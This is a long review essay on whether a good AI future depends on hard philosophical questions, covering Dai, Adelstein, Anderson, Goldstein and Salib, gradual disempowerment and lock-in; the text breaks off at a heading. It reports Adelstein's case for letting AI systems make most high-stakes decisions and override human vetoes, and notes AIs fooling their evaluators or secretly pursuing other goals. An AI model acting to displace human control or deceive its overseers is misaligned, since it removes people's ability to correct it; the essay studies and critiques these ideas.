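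The two cases fit Weber's view that interests drive people to act and ideas set the direction, but both come from a state that could force everyone in the same direction. A government that misunderstands incentives and bans every other kind of farm can ruin a whole country's harvest, while a farmer who makes the same mistake may ruin one farm. Where people can act on different theories, a false one should usually do less damage, unless nearly everyone believes it.

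## The argument that a good future depends on hard philosophical questions

China's leaders gave up collective farming and the one-child policy partly because hunger and an ageing population were hard to miss. A civilisation that filled galaxies with the wrong kind of mind might never notice anything amiss. In February 2019 Dai explained why this worried him in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. The argument has three premises:

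1. A good long-run future requires right answers to many philosophical questions.
2. People find these questions very hard.
3. AI may speed up technology without speeding up philosophy as much.

If all three are true, people may gain the power to reshape the universe before they know what to do with it. The future could then lose most of its value even if AI systems do exactly what their users intend.

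### What a wrong answer could cost

Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) lists several of these questions, including the foundations of probability and decision theory, what moral claims are about, and whether we could influence universes far larger than our own. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai also mentions whether insects and simple learning algorithms deserve moral concern. The table gives examples of how mistakes on such questions could do harm.

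| Question | What a mistake might lead to |
|---|---|
| Which minds can suffer or flourish? | People mistreat vast numbers of digital minds, or fill space with machines that feel nothing |
| Is it good to create extra happy lives? | People leave most of the universe empty, or crowd it with lives barely worth living |
| Are there moral facts? | People lock in one generation's tastes, or obey an authority that doesn't exist |
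| How should someone choose when others can predict the choice? | AI systems give in to threats, or miss agreements that would have helped everyone |
| Can we influence much larger universes? | People neglect most of what they could have affected, or give up real benefits for imaginary ones |

The second question shows how large the losses could be. Totalism is the view that a population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2, and the same resources could support either a trillion lives with a welfare of 1 each or a billion lives with a welfare of 10 each.

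| Value, in billions | A trillion lives | A billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 1,000 | 10 |
| Critical-level theory | −1,000 | 8 |

Totalists would say that choosing the smaller population loses 99% of the possible value, while critical-level theorists would say the larger population is far worse than an empty universe. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, makes a similar comparison in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought.

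If people compromise, perhaps nobody needs the right answer. Adelstein suggests that if there are no moral facts, decisions should follow a "parliament" in which each theory has as many seats as reflective people would give it. But simply dividing territory wouldn't satisfy everyone. If totalists filled half the universe in the example, critical-level theorists would still consider the result a disaster.

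Another option is never to pursue any set of values to its limit. A commenter on Dai's recent work proposes starting with changes that almost nobody thinks wrong, such as ending poverty. This would avoid the worst mistakes, but it might forgo most of what a very rich civilisation could achieve. Another commenter rejects the search for a correct moral theory, arguing that morality consists of rules that helped tribes survive, but accepts that people should settle some specific questions before doing anything irreversible.

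### Why people find the questions hard

Dai thinks that philosophy may be able to solve almost any problem, but very slowly. A proof can settle a dispute in mathematics, whereas philosophers may always face another objection. Dai compares philosophy to a machine that keeps revising its answer and may eventually stop at the right one, though nobody watching can tell whether it has.

The Sleeping Beauty puzzle gives some idea of the difficulty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Some philosophers say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always expected to wake. Others say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

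In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that 1/3 is the right answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) complains that stubborn defenders of 1/3 end up accepting absurdities. By similar reasoning, a theory on which the universe contains a trillion times as many observers becomes a trillion times as likely, before anyone runs an experiment. A civilisation that reasoned wrongly about this could be almost certain of a false theory of the universe.

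People may still be able to make progress on these questions. Adelstein thinks philosophers have learned, for example, that the best population is not just the one with the highest average welfare. The philosopher Toby Ord told Dai that he wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful claim. It could mean that people are too slow to answer philosophical questions before they have to act.

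### Five ways AI could still go right

Dai's 2019 post listed five ways out, though his writing gives reasons to doubt each of them.

People have worked on some important philosophical problems for thousands of years without settling them, so it may be hard to solve them in advance and program the answers into AI.

They could instead come to understand philosophical reasoning about as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into AI. Dai calls this solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai reported making little progress and finding almost nobody else working on it. One acquaintance was confident of having a solution but was too busy to publish or discuss it. Another thought the problem was important but was better suited to other work.

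AI could also learn philosophy from people. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, judging them, and changing how one does both in response to past arguments. AI might learn to judge ideas by copying people's judgments. But it would have few examples of people proposing important new ideas, and it couldn't observe the changes inside their heads. If it searched for the arguments it had learned to rate highest, it might find ones that exploited flaws in its judgment.

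A variant would let simulated people do the thinking in a safe environment. That avoids having to copy their reasoning from the outside, but it preserves their flaws.

Everyone could agree to stop developing technology after building AI but before settling space, and spend thousands or even millions of years thinking. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Dai warns that people might go wrong early in such a period, or end it too soon because they were overconfident.

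Finally, AI systems that obey their users could protect people who care about philosophy and secure them a fair share of the universe while they look for answers. But obedient AI would also help other users lock in a religion or ideology, and Dai fears that many might do so to show their loyalty. If careful people controlled 10% of resources and everyone else wasted theirs, the future would have at most 10% of its possible value.

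### Whether the answers can wait

Ord, who proposed a "long reflection" in his book *The Precipice*, would delay only radical steps such as building superintelligent AI or spreading through the galaxy. He would ideally like the reflection to last thousands of years, and has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future.

Suppose waiting a million years would reduce the future's resources by 1%, at a steady rate. Waiting 10,000 years would then reduce them by 0.01%. If that time raised the chance of finding the right answers from 10% to 50%, and a future based on wrong answers had no value, waiting would raise the future's expected value from 10% of the maximum to just under 50%.

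Humanity as a whole therefore seems to lose little by waiting. But a group that kept expanding while the others paused to think could take resources from them, so waiting requires the kind of coordination that Assadi considers hard to achieve. Some questions will also come up sooner. A company may be able to build and sell digital minds long before anyone knows whether they can suffer.

### Whether anyone would act on the answers

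Barnett would expect most people to ignore the answers to these questions even if they had them. Adelstein largely agrees. Anyone can already ask philosophers how to do the most good, but hardly anyone does, and people who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. The experiments with ethics classes found a small effect, though somewhat larger than this suggests.

Philosophical answers could matter more if a few people can build them into something that many others use. For example, Anthropic has published a document describing the character it wants its AI, Claude, to have. In a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, the company hopes that Claude will follow a "true, universal ethics" if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow the consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow into, or the document's own ideals if there is no such consensus. People who use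 Claude to write emails didn't choose these priorities, and most have probably never thought about them.

Customers and competitors still limit which philosophical commitments a company can build into its AI. If customers prefer an AI that simply obeys, the company might have to drop a commitment, however good the arguments for it.

### Dai's examples of philosophy helping

On LessWrong, another AI safety researcher asked Dai what had gone most right in the world, and how philosophical competence or reasoning about consequences had contributed. Dai replied that good examples were hard to find because people are so bad at both, but offered five.

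| Dai's example | The researcher's response |
|---|---|
| Game theory about nuclear deterrence, which helped prevent large-scale war | It may have made war more likely. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, was very aggressive, and the Soviets apparently didn't have the theory |
| Economics, which supported markets, property rights and rules on monopolies | The most solid example |
| Analytic philosophy, which asked important questions and set out plausible answers | Its clearest successes came when it turned into science or mathematics, as with probability |
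| Movements that stressed moral uncertainty and saw the importance of AI safety | Too early to judge |
| MIRI, an AI safety organisation that changed its strategy in response to arguments | Too early to judge |

The researcher concluded that people should look for plans that don't depend on things they are very bad at. Humanity has solved many big problems without much philosophy, and scientific skill and good character might be enough again. Before the researcher gave his examples, Dai had said that relying on virtues or fixed rules probably worked better when the world changed slowly and people had more chances to learn from their mistakes. Dai doubted that virtues alone could produce good strategies on the first try in a fast-changing world.

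The list is weak evidence that philosophical competence has improved the world. But Dai's point about the pace of change explains why the world might need such competence more in future than it did in the past. People could abandon collective farms after seeing them fail, but they might not get a second chance after locking in the wrong values.

Their views are also closer than they sound. Dai thinks philosophy has done best when it found methods for other fields, such as logic and the scientific method, instead of answering their questions one by one. The researcher was "very much on board" with doing the same for ethics and intelligence. But if philosophy succeeds by turning into a new field, historians will tend to credit that field with the successes.

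### Why AI advances faster where answers can be checked

Developers can train AI by having it make many attempts at a problem and rewarding the ones that succeed. This works well if they can easily tell which attempts succeeded. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 arguments, of which ten are right. If they are mathematical proofs in a suitable format, a computer can pick out the ten. If they are philosophical arguments, a human judge might accept 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge would then accept nine right arguments and 99 wrong ones, so only about 8% of the arguments the AI learned to imitate would be right.

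AI's recent record fits this pattern. By late 2026, AI had solved famous problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but it was weaker at open-ended work. Bentham's Bulldog rates current AI models' answers to philosophical questions above those of most undergraduates but below those of PhD students.

The gap may be temporary. The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science that differs in method from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argues that, if he is right, AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. If philosophers also make progress mostly in small steps, many copies of an AI could work on different steps at once. The post nonetheless concludes that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

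Dai doubts such parallels because people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. A commenter on the post notes that logic and set theory give an imperfect but useful formal account of mathematics, and that there is a similar account of how to predict from evidence, but nobody has anything comparable for philosophy. Dai adds that many cryptographers are brilliant and careful but not good philosophers, so skill in cryptography and skill in philosophy may be partly separate. That is only a personal impression, and people who are good at philosophy may choose other careers.

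It is also unclear how much philosophy anyone can do by thinking alone. Adelstein expects AI to progress quickly in philosophy because the field needs few experiments. A commenter who was building a company took the opposite view, telling Dai that people get confused when they reason at length without feedback from the world. He or she thought running the company would probably teach more philosophy than thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions running a company would clarify. If the commenter is right, a million copies of an AI could argue for the equivalent of centuries without making progress.

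### Testing methods on questions with known answers

Adelstein thinks a proposal by Carl Shulman is arguably the most promising way around the problem. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general theories. Developers would test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best.

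The proposal assumes that good reasoning about checkable questions is also good reasoning about uncheckable ones. But two AIs might do equally well in physics and forecasting and still disagree about whether a digital mind can suffer, because their reasoning differs in ways the test doesn't measure. Better scores would not help if every AI got nearly everything right. In reply to a reader, Adelstein agreed to add philosophical cases where people are already confident of the answer. That would catch some bad methods, but it would also penalise an AI for being right when people are confidently wrong.

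Another plan is for human philosophers to grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning. Developers would use the grades to train better systems, which would grade the next generation, and so on. This could work because it is often easier to recognise good philosophy than to produce it. But each step has to succeed. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, those standards would have only a 36% chance of surviving 20 generations. According to Forethought, Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for its podcast, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

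Adelstein would check the results by seeing whether AIs trained in different ways reached the same conclusions. Agreement would be better evidence if the AIs had little else in common. AIs that all learned from the same human writing could agree because they had learned the same mistakes from it.

Adelstein thinks there is about a 60% chance that humanity could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* argues that sufficiently advanced AI would be philosophical. Both could be right even if people have to make irreversible choices before such AI exists.

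### Whether to hand the questions to AI

Adelstein would go further than asking AI for advice and let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions once they are reliably aligned and good at philosophy. He expects them to be more virtuous and cleverer than people, and able to decide quickly enough when technology is changing fast. He compares giving people a veto to letting a beginner overrule a chess champion's moves.

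Adelstein compares three futures. In the best, civilisation pursues the right values. The second, a compromise between reasonable moral theories, would probably have less than 10% of the best future's value. The third, which pursues no particular values, would probably have less than 10% of the second's value, and so less than 1% of the best future's. Adelstein expects the third if people keep control. On these figures, handing control to AI would be better than keeping it even if doing so had only a one-in-ten chance of producing the best future and otherwise produced nothing of value. But the figures are guesses, and the comparison omits the possibility that AI with bad values creates something worse than nothing.

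Adelstein would require safeguards. Developers should have strong evidence that the AI isn't secretly pursuing other goals. Professional philosophers could judge whether it surpassed the best humans. It should also prove itself first on smaller tasks, such as running a company. People might keep the solar system while AI decided what to do with distant galaxies, and an early handover should ideally be reversible. Adelstein also argues that if digital minds come to vastly outnumber humans, letting humans make every decision would exclude nearly everyone affected.

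A month later, in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai rejected the assumption that things will turn out fine if aligned AI does the thinking for us. He argues that people are not fit to build, oversee or serve as a model for powerful AI, because they are bad at philosophy without realising it, are easy to manipulate with plausible arguments, and often use morality to compete for status. These flaws would affect the safeguards too, since an AI might fool the philosophers deciding whether it was wise enough.

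Shulman had been more hopeful in an earlier exchange with Dai. He argued that aligned AI could make science's methods of correcting itself far easier to use and apply them to every kind of question, including philosophical ones. AI systems could cross-examine each other, and people could check the systems' answers for consistency and test their forecasts. Shulman expected this to produce strong agreement if it worked. Dai replied that he hadn't seen enough detail to judge, and that most new ideas in philosophy and AI safety fail.

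Another commenter asked Dai why people would trust AI that was bad at philosophy, when they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at maths. Dai replied, in part, that AI may become very good at persuasion, and that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy but not from every philosophical mistake. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025), he adds that some dangers are hard for decision-makers to see, so companies are unlikely to build even a good solution into the AI they release.

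Adelstein's plan also has to overcome people's indifference to moral advice. He wants AI to have power because he expects people to ignore its advice when they dislike it, but then they have little reason to give power to the AI that offers it. He suggests that they might do so anyway because AI will be so much more capable, just as a chief executive may choose an able successor with somewhat different values. In that case, competition would largely determine which AI systems took over. Companies would have an obvious reason to choose an AI that was good at making money to run their business, but much less reason to care whether it was good at philosophy.

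## Collective moral learning and what could end it

Britain ended slavery and Chinese families stopped binding their daughters' feet without settling what moral claims are about or what well-being is. So a civilisation may not need great philosophers, human or artificial, if it can dependably find and correct its moral errors. Philosophers disagree about how such collective moral learning works and whether it would survive advanced AI.

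### How a society might find its errors

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, suggests judging moral change by the process that produced it. People who say that their society has made moral progress usually judge the past by their own values, which assumes that those values are better. But if people changed their norms because they learned something, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. Anderson describes two ways people can learn, by reducing the biases in their moral thinking and by trying to live under different rules to see what happens.

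Anderson is most concerned about the bias that comes from power, since people who make the rules can suit themselves and ignore anyone who objects. In the podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Examining Ethics, 2018), she discusses the eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet, who accepted that his society violated the rights of women and slaves. He wanted women to have equal rights at once but would have kept most slaves in bondage for decades, partly to spare their owners from ruin.

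American slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Many sincerely believed it, so debating them achieved little. Anderson thinks people's actions were much better evidence. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not move south to become slaves. She compares protest and resistance to blinding in drug trials, which corrects for a known bias but doesn't guarantee the right answer.

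After emancipation, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to work out what free labour meant in practice. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms of their work than many white abolitionists would have given them based on moral argument alone.

But people also protest against good reforms. Southern slaveholders fought a war to keep slavery, and the strength of their resistance was no evidence that they were right. Anderson could reply that the slaveholders' opinions already had too much influence. That seems correct, but then observers must judge who holds power before they can learn anything from a protest.

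The philosopher Philip Kitcher wants societies to learn more deliberately. His *Moral progress* treats progress as overcoming people's current problems rather than approaching a fixed goal. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he thinks people invented morality to make up for their limited sympathy for each other. He believes the abolition of slavery and the expansion of opportunities for women took longer than necessary because nobody had a good method. His method is a conversation that represents everyone a problem affects, in which participants try to understand each other's feelings as well as their arguments.

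For climate change, the conversation would have to represent future generations. Kitcher thinks France's Citizens' Convention on Climate was a good start. But whoever speaks for people who don't exist yet may misjudge what they would want. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, also sees a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. If the organisers of a conversation about slavery had excluded everyone who felt no sympathy for slaves, they would have decided much of the question in advance, but if they had included the slaveholders, the conversation might have made no progress.

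People's willingness to listen may depend on how safe they feel. Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *The evolution of moral progress*, compare hostility towards outsiders to the armour of certain water fleas. The fleas grow spines and helmets only if they detect predators' chemicals in the water, because armour slows them down and uses energy. Hostility likewise loses people trade and alliances, so it would have helped our ancestors to be hostile only when outsiders seemed dangerous. Buchanan and Powell therefore call a morality that includes outsiders a "luxury good", which spreads widely only where life is fairly secure.

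A false belief that outsiders are dangerous can have the same effect as a real threat, and leaders sometimes gain by spreading such a belief. Buchanan (2020) adds in *Précis* that tribal thinking makes political disputes look like emergencies in which ordinary moral limits don't apply.

The evolutionary part of this theory is hard to test, since nobody can observe how early humans treated strangers. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people's concern for outsiders varies with their circumstances. *Butchering Benevolence* raises the more serious objection that if this concern lasts only in good conditions, it is unrealistic to expect it where it matters most.

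On this theory, economic growth supports moral learning by making people secure, and an arms race could undo it. But security, though necessary, is not enough. People in rich countries are safer than their ancestors were, yet they keep far more animals in factory farms.

### Why past progress may not continue

In their essay on convergence for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons not to rely on moral progress. Our values came from the history we are judging, so we should expect it to seem to have moved towards them. People with other values can judge that history very differently. For example, if American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the country would now have over a billion people, so totalists might regard the move to small families as an enormous loss.

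Anderson's focus on process reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people still have to agree on which changes count as learning. A religious conservative might see the decline of traditional sexual morality as a loss of knowledge.

The causes of past progress may also be temporary. Liberal values might have spread largely by accident, and perhaps would not have spread if Germany had won the Second World War. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown traces abolition to an unusual set of circumstances, which supports this reading. Alternatively, industrial economies may favour liberal values, as some interpretations of the World Values Survey suggest. The economic conditions that favour them could then disappear once human labour has no economic value.

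Pressure to conform is another possible cause. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, after the federal government pressed the church to end it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Many past victims of injustice could also speak for themselves, as women and enslaved people did when they argued, protested and organised. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't, so others must act for them, as voters did on hen cages.

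Digital minds could be in a worse position than chickens. Developers might make them unable to refuse work and also design them to enjoy a kind of servitude that is bad for them. Slaves who ran away disproved their owners' claims that they were content, but a digital mind designed without the desire to leave would provide no such evidence. People could also make the opposite mistake and give up a great deal to help machines that plead for freedom but feel nothing.

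Better reasoning might reveal such errors without any protest, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that it would lead most people to the same view. People today have done little moral reflection, so their agreement is like that of walkers who have gone only ten metres in different directions from the same spot. After 100 miles they could be far apart. If there are moral facts, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure might disagree about which experiences are best.

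### Partial agreement and trade

Forethought puts more hope in a future where only some people find the right values and trade with everyone else. For example, a majority that wanted an ordinary utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to a minority that wanted as many happy lives as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted without changing its mind.

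Trade could also protect digital minds from other people's errors. Suppose that treating these minds well would cost their owners 1% of the world's income, and that people with 5% of the world's income care deeply about it. Those people could pay the owners the full cost and keep four-fifths of their money, although they would have to prevent free riding among themselves, as with any moral public good. If good treatment cost 10% of the world's income, they couldn't afford to pay for all of it.

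Trade reduces the harm that moral errors do, but only if someone with resources has the right moral views. If a few people hold all the power, perhaps none of them will. Trade also helps less when two groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. For example, two religions that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god have little to offer each other.

Some trades may need to happen early. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares them to insurance, which nobody can usefully buy after lightning has struck the house. Two countries that don't know which will lead in AI might both gain by agreeing to share the benefits. Once one has won, it has less reason to agree. So waiting until people are wiser risks losing these trades, although an early bargain may reflect the mistakes people are making at the time.

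A greater danger is that people who can bargain can also make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover pays. The animal lover loses either way, by paying or by seeing the threat carried out. Suppose a group believes that the same resources can do 50 times as much harm as good. If others used 2% of all resources to carry out threats against the group, it would consider the harm greater than all the good the remaining 98% could do.

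People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to more ruthless people. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether a legal system could reliably prevent this. They say there is little public research on such threats, partly because writing about them might encourage people to make them.

### Markets, elections and the comparison with Marx

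Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib think this debate pays too little attention to institutions. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to run even a civilisation of humans and AIs spread across many galaxies.

Goldstein and Salib compare people who worry about the long-run future with Marx, who identified real dangers in early industrial society, including downward pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth. He expected a crisis that would require a new kind of society. Instead, wages rose enormously and democracies built welfare states. They say nobody could have predicted details such as ultrasound technicians replacing coal miners. In their view, Marx failed to foresee how people and institutions would adjust.

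Markets help people adjust because prices reflect knowledge that buyers and workers can't easily put into words. Elections help because voters can remove a government when things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. By contrast, China's collective farms lasted two decades after the famine under leaders whom voters couldn't replace.

Elections also give leaders more reason to spend money well. Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend in a country of a million voters, and could buy a public good worth $3,000 to each of them. A ruler who needs only 1,000 supporters can pay each one $1 million and ignore everyone else. A leader who needs 500,000 can pay each only $2,000, so the public good will win more support.

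Goldstein and Salib think Forethought also underestimates trade. Even two groups that each want as much of the universe as possible can gain if one specialises in spacecraft and the other in computing, because together they can reach and use more of it.

Goldstein and Salib are also more hopeful about moral progress. They argue that a community can avoid unwelcome moral arguments by cutting itself off, but it then loses the benefits of dealing with others. This pressure to stay open favours the truth only if open debate tends to spread true ideas rather than merely catchy ones, which they state but do not defend at length. They add that moral progress is not an especially "load-bearing" part of their argument, since markets can satisfy the preferences of selfish people.

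The comparison with Marx shows how easily a forecaster can overlook ways a society might adapt. But this is only one failed forecast, and the adjustments Marx missed mostly helped people who could vote, strike or buy things. Markets in the same period also supplied slave-grown cotton efficiently, and elections in the United States did not free the slaves who grew it. Liberal institutions seem much better at correcting mistakes that hurt voters and customers than mistakes that hurt anyone else.

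### Whether AIs should vote

One remedy is to include the victims of moral errors in the legal and political system. Goldstein and Salib would give legal rights and duties to AIs that have goals of their own. Those AIs could then own property, make contracts and perhaps vote.

Voting is the hard part because people can copy AIs cheaply. In a country with 100 million human voters, a company that ran 200 million copies of one AI could win every election. Goldstein and Salib suggest safeguards such as limiting AIs' total share of the vote, restricting copying, or denying the vote to AIs that only do what their owners want. They say the right choice depends partly on whether AIs have well-being that matters morally.

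So good institutions can't entirely avoid the philosophical questions that worry Dai. A democracy that wrongly excludes digital minds could exploit them indefinitely without its voters noticing a problem, and one that wrongly includes them could hand control of the government to whoever owns the most computers. Measuring welfare by satisfied preferences, as the economic case for markets does, doesn't help either, because an AI that developers had built to love servitude would count as very well off.

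### If people lose their bargaining power

Liberal institutions serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and that about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs police who will obey orders.

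AI could gradually remove each of these needs. Unions would lose their leverage if employers could replace strikers with AI. A government that taxed AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Automated police would not refuse to fire on a crowd. All this could happen without a plot by AIs or anyone else, because firms and states that kept humans in charge might fall behind those that didn't, as in Assadi's evolutionary future.

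Culture could change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues, like Hanson, think that competition between societies used to limit harmful ideas. If AIs can create and spread ideas by themselves, a harmful ideology could thrive even as its human followers suffered.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments respond by taxing AI and giving people the money, people will become dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. They compare such a state to oil-rich countries whose governments need little tax from their citizens.

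Goldstein and Salib reject this comparison. They say the research on oil states concerned governments that got their income from abroad and needed few people to collect it. If private citizens own the AIs, the government still needs those citizens to pay tax. Even if one company owned all the AIs, voters could take its profits and share them out. People would then have money to spend, so businesses would still make what people wanted. Wages might not collapse either, because businesses could still find it worthwhile to hire people for some jobs while AIs did more valuable work. That would change if AIs and humans competed for scarce necessities such as land or energy.

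This reply is strong as long as governments obey voters, but it doesn't explain why they would continue to. Goldstein and Salib cite a theory that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. According to the theory, the poor would not have trusted a mere promise of higher taxes on the rich, since the rich could break it once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote made the promise hard to break. If AI made revolution impossible, elites would have much less to fear from taking the vote away.

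Goldstein and Salib answer that new weapons might also make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AIs with their own goals might come into conflict with rulers. More dangerous citizens would bring serious dangers of their own, and a conflict between AIs and rulers might produce a bargain that protected AIs but not people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A long halt would give institutions more time to adjust.

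Losing bargaining power would also damage moral learning, even if everyone remained rich. Anderson argues that protest works when it makes it hard for powerful people to carry on as usual. A strike by workers nobody needs wouldn't do that. Their arguments might be as good as earlier protesters', but powerful people could ignore them more easily. Economic forces have so far helped people correct moral errors by giving many of the victims something to withhold, and AI could take that leverage away.

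### If rulers and generations stop changing

Moral learning also depends on people leaving power. If each new leader has a one-in-four chance of reversing a bad policy, the policy lasts on average until the fourth change of leader. That takes 20 years if leaders change every five years and 160 years if they change every 40, but the policy may never end if one ruler never leaves.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a set of values almost indefinitely. Their argument assumes a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power. Goldstein and Salib object that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, individual rights and the separation of powers are meant to prevent one. They see no obvious way for AI to produce such an institution in today's democracies.

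Past experience offers only limited reassurance, because no past government could run an army or a civil service without people. A dictatorship might also develop the technology first. But Goldstein and Salib are right that the main uncertainty is political. AI that can preserve values for a million years will lock in particular values only if someone has the power to impose them or enough people agree to them.

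Such an agreement could come from the kind of bargain Forethought hopes for. Groups with different values will trade more readily if advanced AI can enforce their contracts, because they won't have to trust each other. But a contract that nobody can break also binds people who later discover it was a mistake. Goldstein and Salib doubt that people would want such permanent deals when they already have ordinary contracts and laws, but a group that feared losing all its influence might want one very much.

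A society could instead put off irreversible decisions until it had reflected longer. Goldstein and Salib worry that this would require illiberal bans. An economy growing at 3% a year grows several hundredfold in 200 years, so people who wanted to finish reflecting before their world changed radically would have to stop even ordinary growth. This objection is weaker against Ord's long reflection, which would delay only radical steps. But someone would have to enforce the delay, and might gain dangerous power by doing so.

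Longer lives could help or hurt. Goldstein and Salib expect people who live for thousands of years to take more care of the future, since they will have to live in it. They also see regular elections as more valuable when a dictator might otherwise rule for centuries. But elections don't replace the voters, and if Keynes was right that few people adopt new political theories after the age of 30, voters who lived that long might keep choosing new leaders with the same old ideas.

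## Competition among AI developers as a present test

AI companies are now deciding how fast to build a technology that some of their leaders consider dangerous. A company that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't, so these decisions give some evidence about whether stated values can override commercial pressure.

By October 2025 Barnett had co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. That month, in *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compared humanity to a stream running into a valley. They argued that any barriers people put in its way only delay its arrival at the valley floor.

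### The case that nobody steers technology

Their argument has four premises:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so people can invent things only in roughly one order.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, someone soon makes the invention, and often several people do so independently.
3. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent it fail.
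4. AI that can fully replace human workers offers such an advantage.

They conclude that full automation is inevitable, and that people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

The second premise has good examples. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the process still used to make the world's aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) had already argued from such coincidences that if history started again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

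These cases show that the world rarely depends on one inventor. But nobody was trying to stop people making aluminium or telephones, so the cases don't show that a society can't hold back from developing a technology. They also include only things that somebody invented, so any possible technology that everyone passed over would be missing from them.

Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the order of invention is much less fixed than the essay claims. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, and the recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. Barnett could answer that the Aztecs only delayed the inevitable, since Mexico now has wheeled transport. Drago objects that this makes the claim impossible to refute, because any missing technology may still arrive one day. The third premise has a similar problem if people decide which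 advantages were overwhelming only after seeing which technologies spread. But Barnett and colleagues have named AI in advance, so a long halt in its development would count against them.

Drago also points out that governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it became competitive with fossil fuels on cost. Ordinary demand could then help it spread. OpenAI likewise began as a nonprofit whose donors did not expect a return.

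Drago suspects that Mechanize calls automation inevitable partly to recruit engineers. That may explain why the company published its essay, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is right. A better objection is that if hiring engineers speeds up automation, then when automation happens depends on people's choices. Barnett and colleagues accept this but think delay would only postpone the benefits. However, a twenty-year delay could matter a great deal if people used it to learn which machines can suffer or how to keep control of them. People may also get better at coordinating, so the failure of sixteenth-century kings to control the printing press is an imperfect guide to the future.

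### Technologies that people have restrained

| Technology | What happened | Why restraint may have been easier than with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Nobody has developed it | Any competitive advantage would take decades to appear |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Americans almost stopped building new plants | Coal and gas do the same job |
| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | States agreed to phase most of them out | Companies found substitutes |
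| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them, but stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945 | Anyone who used them would risk retaliation |

Barnett and colleagues themselves discuss cloning and nuclear power. They accept that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but note that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

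The table partly supports their third premise, since none of these cases shows people entirely giving up a large and immediate advantage. But the record on nuclear weapons is more encouraging than they suggest, because states have so far avoided the worst use of these weapons even though they failed to prevent their invention. What people do with a technology may matter more for the long-run future than whether they invent it.

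### Promises that depend on rivals

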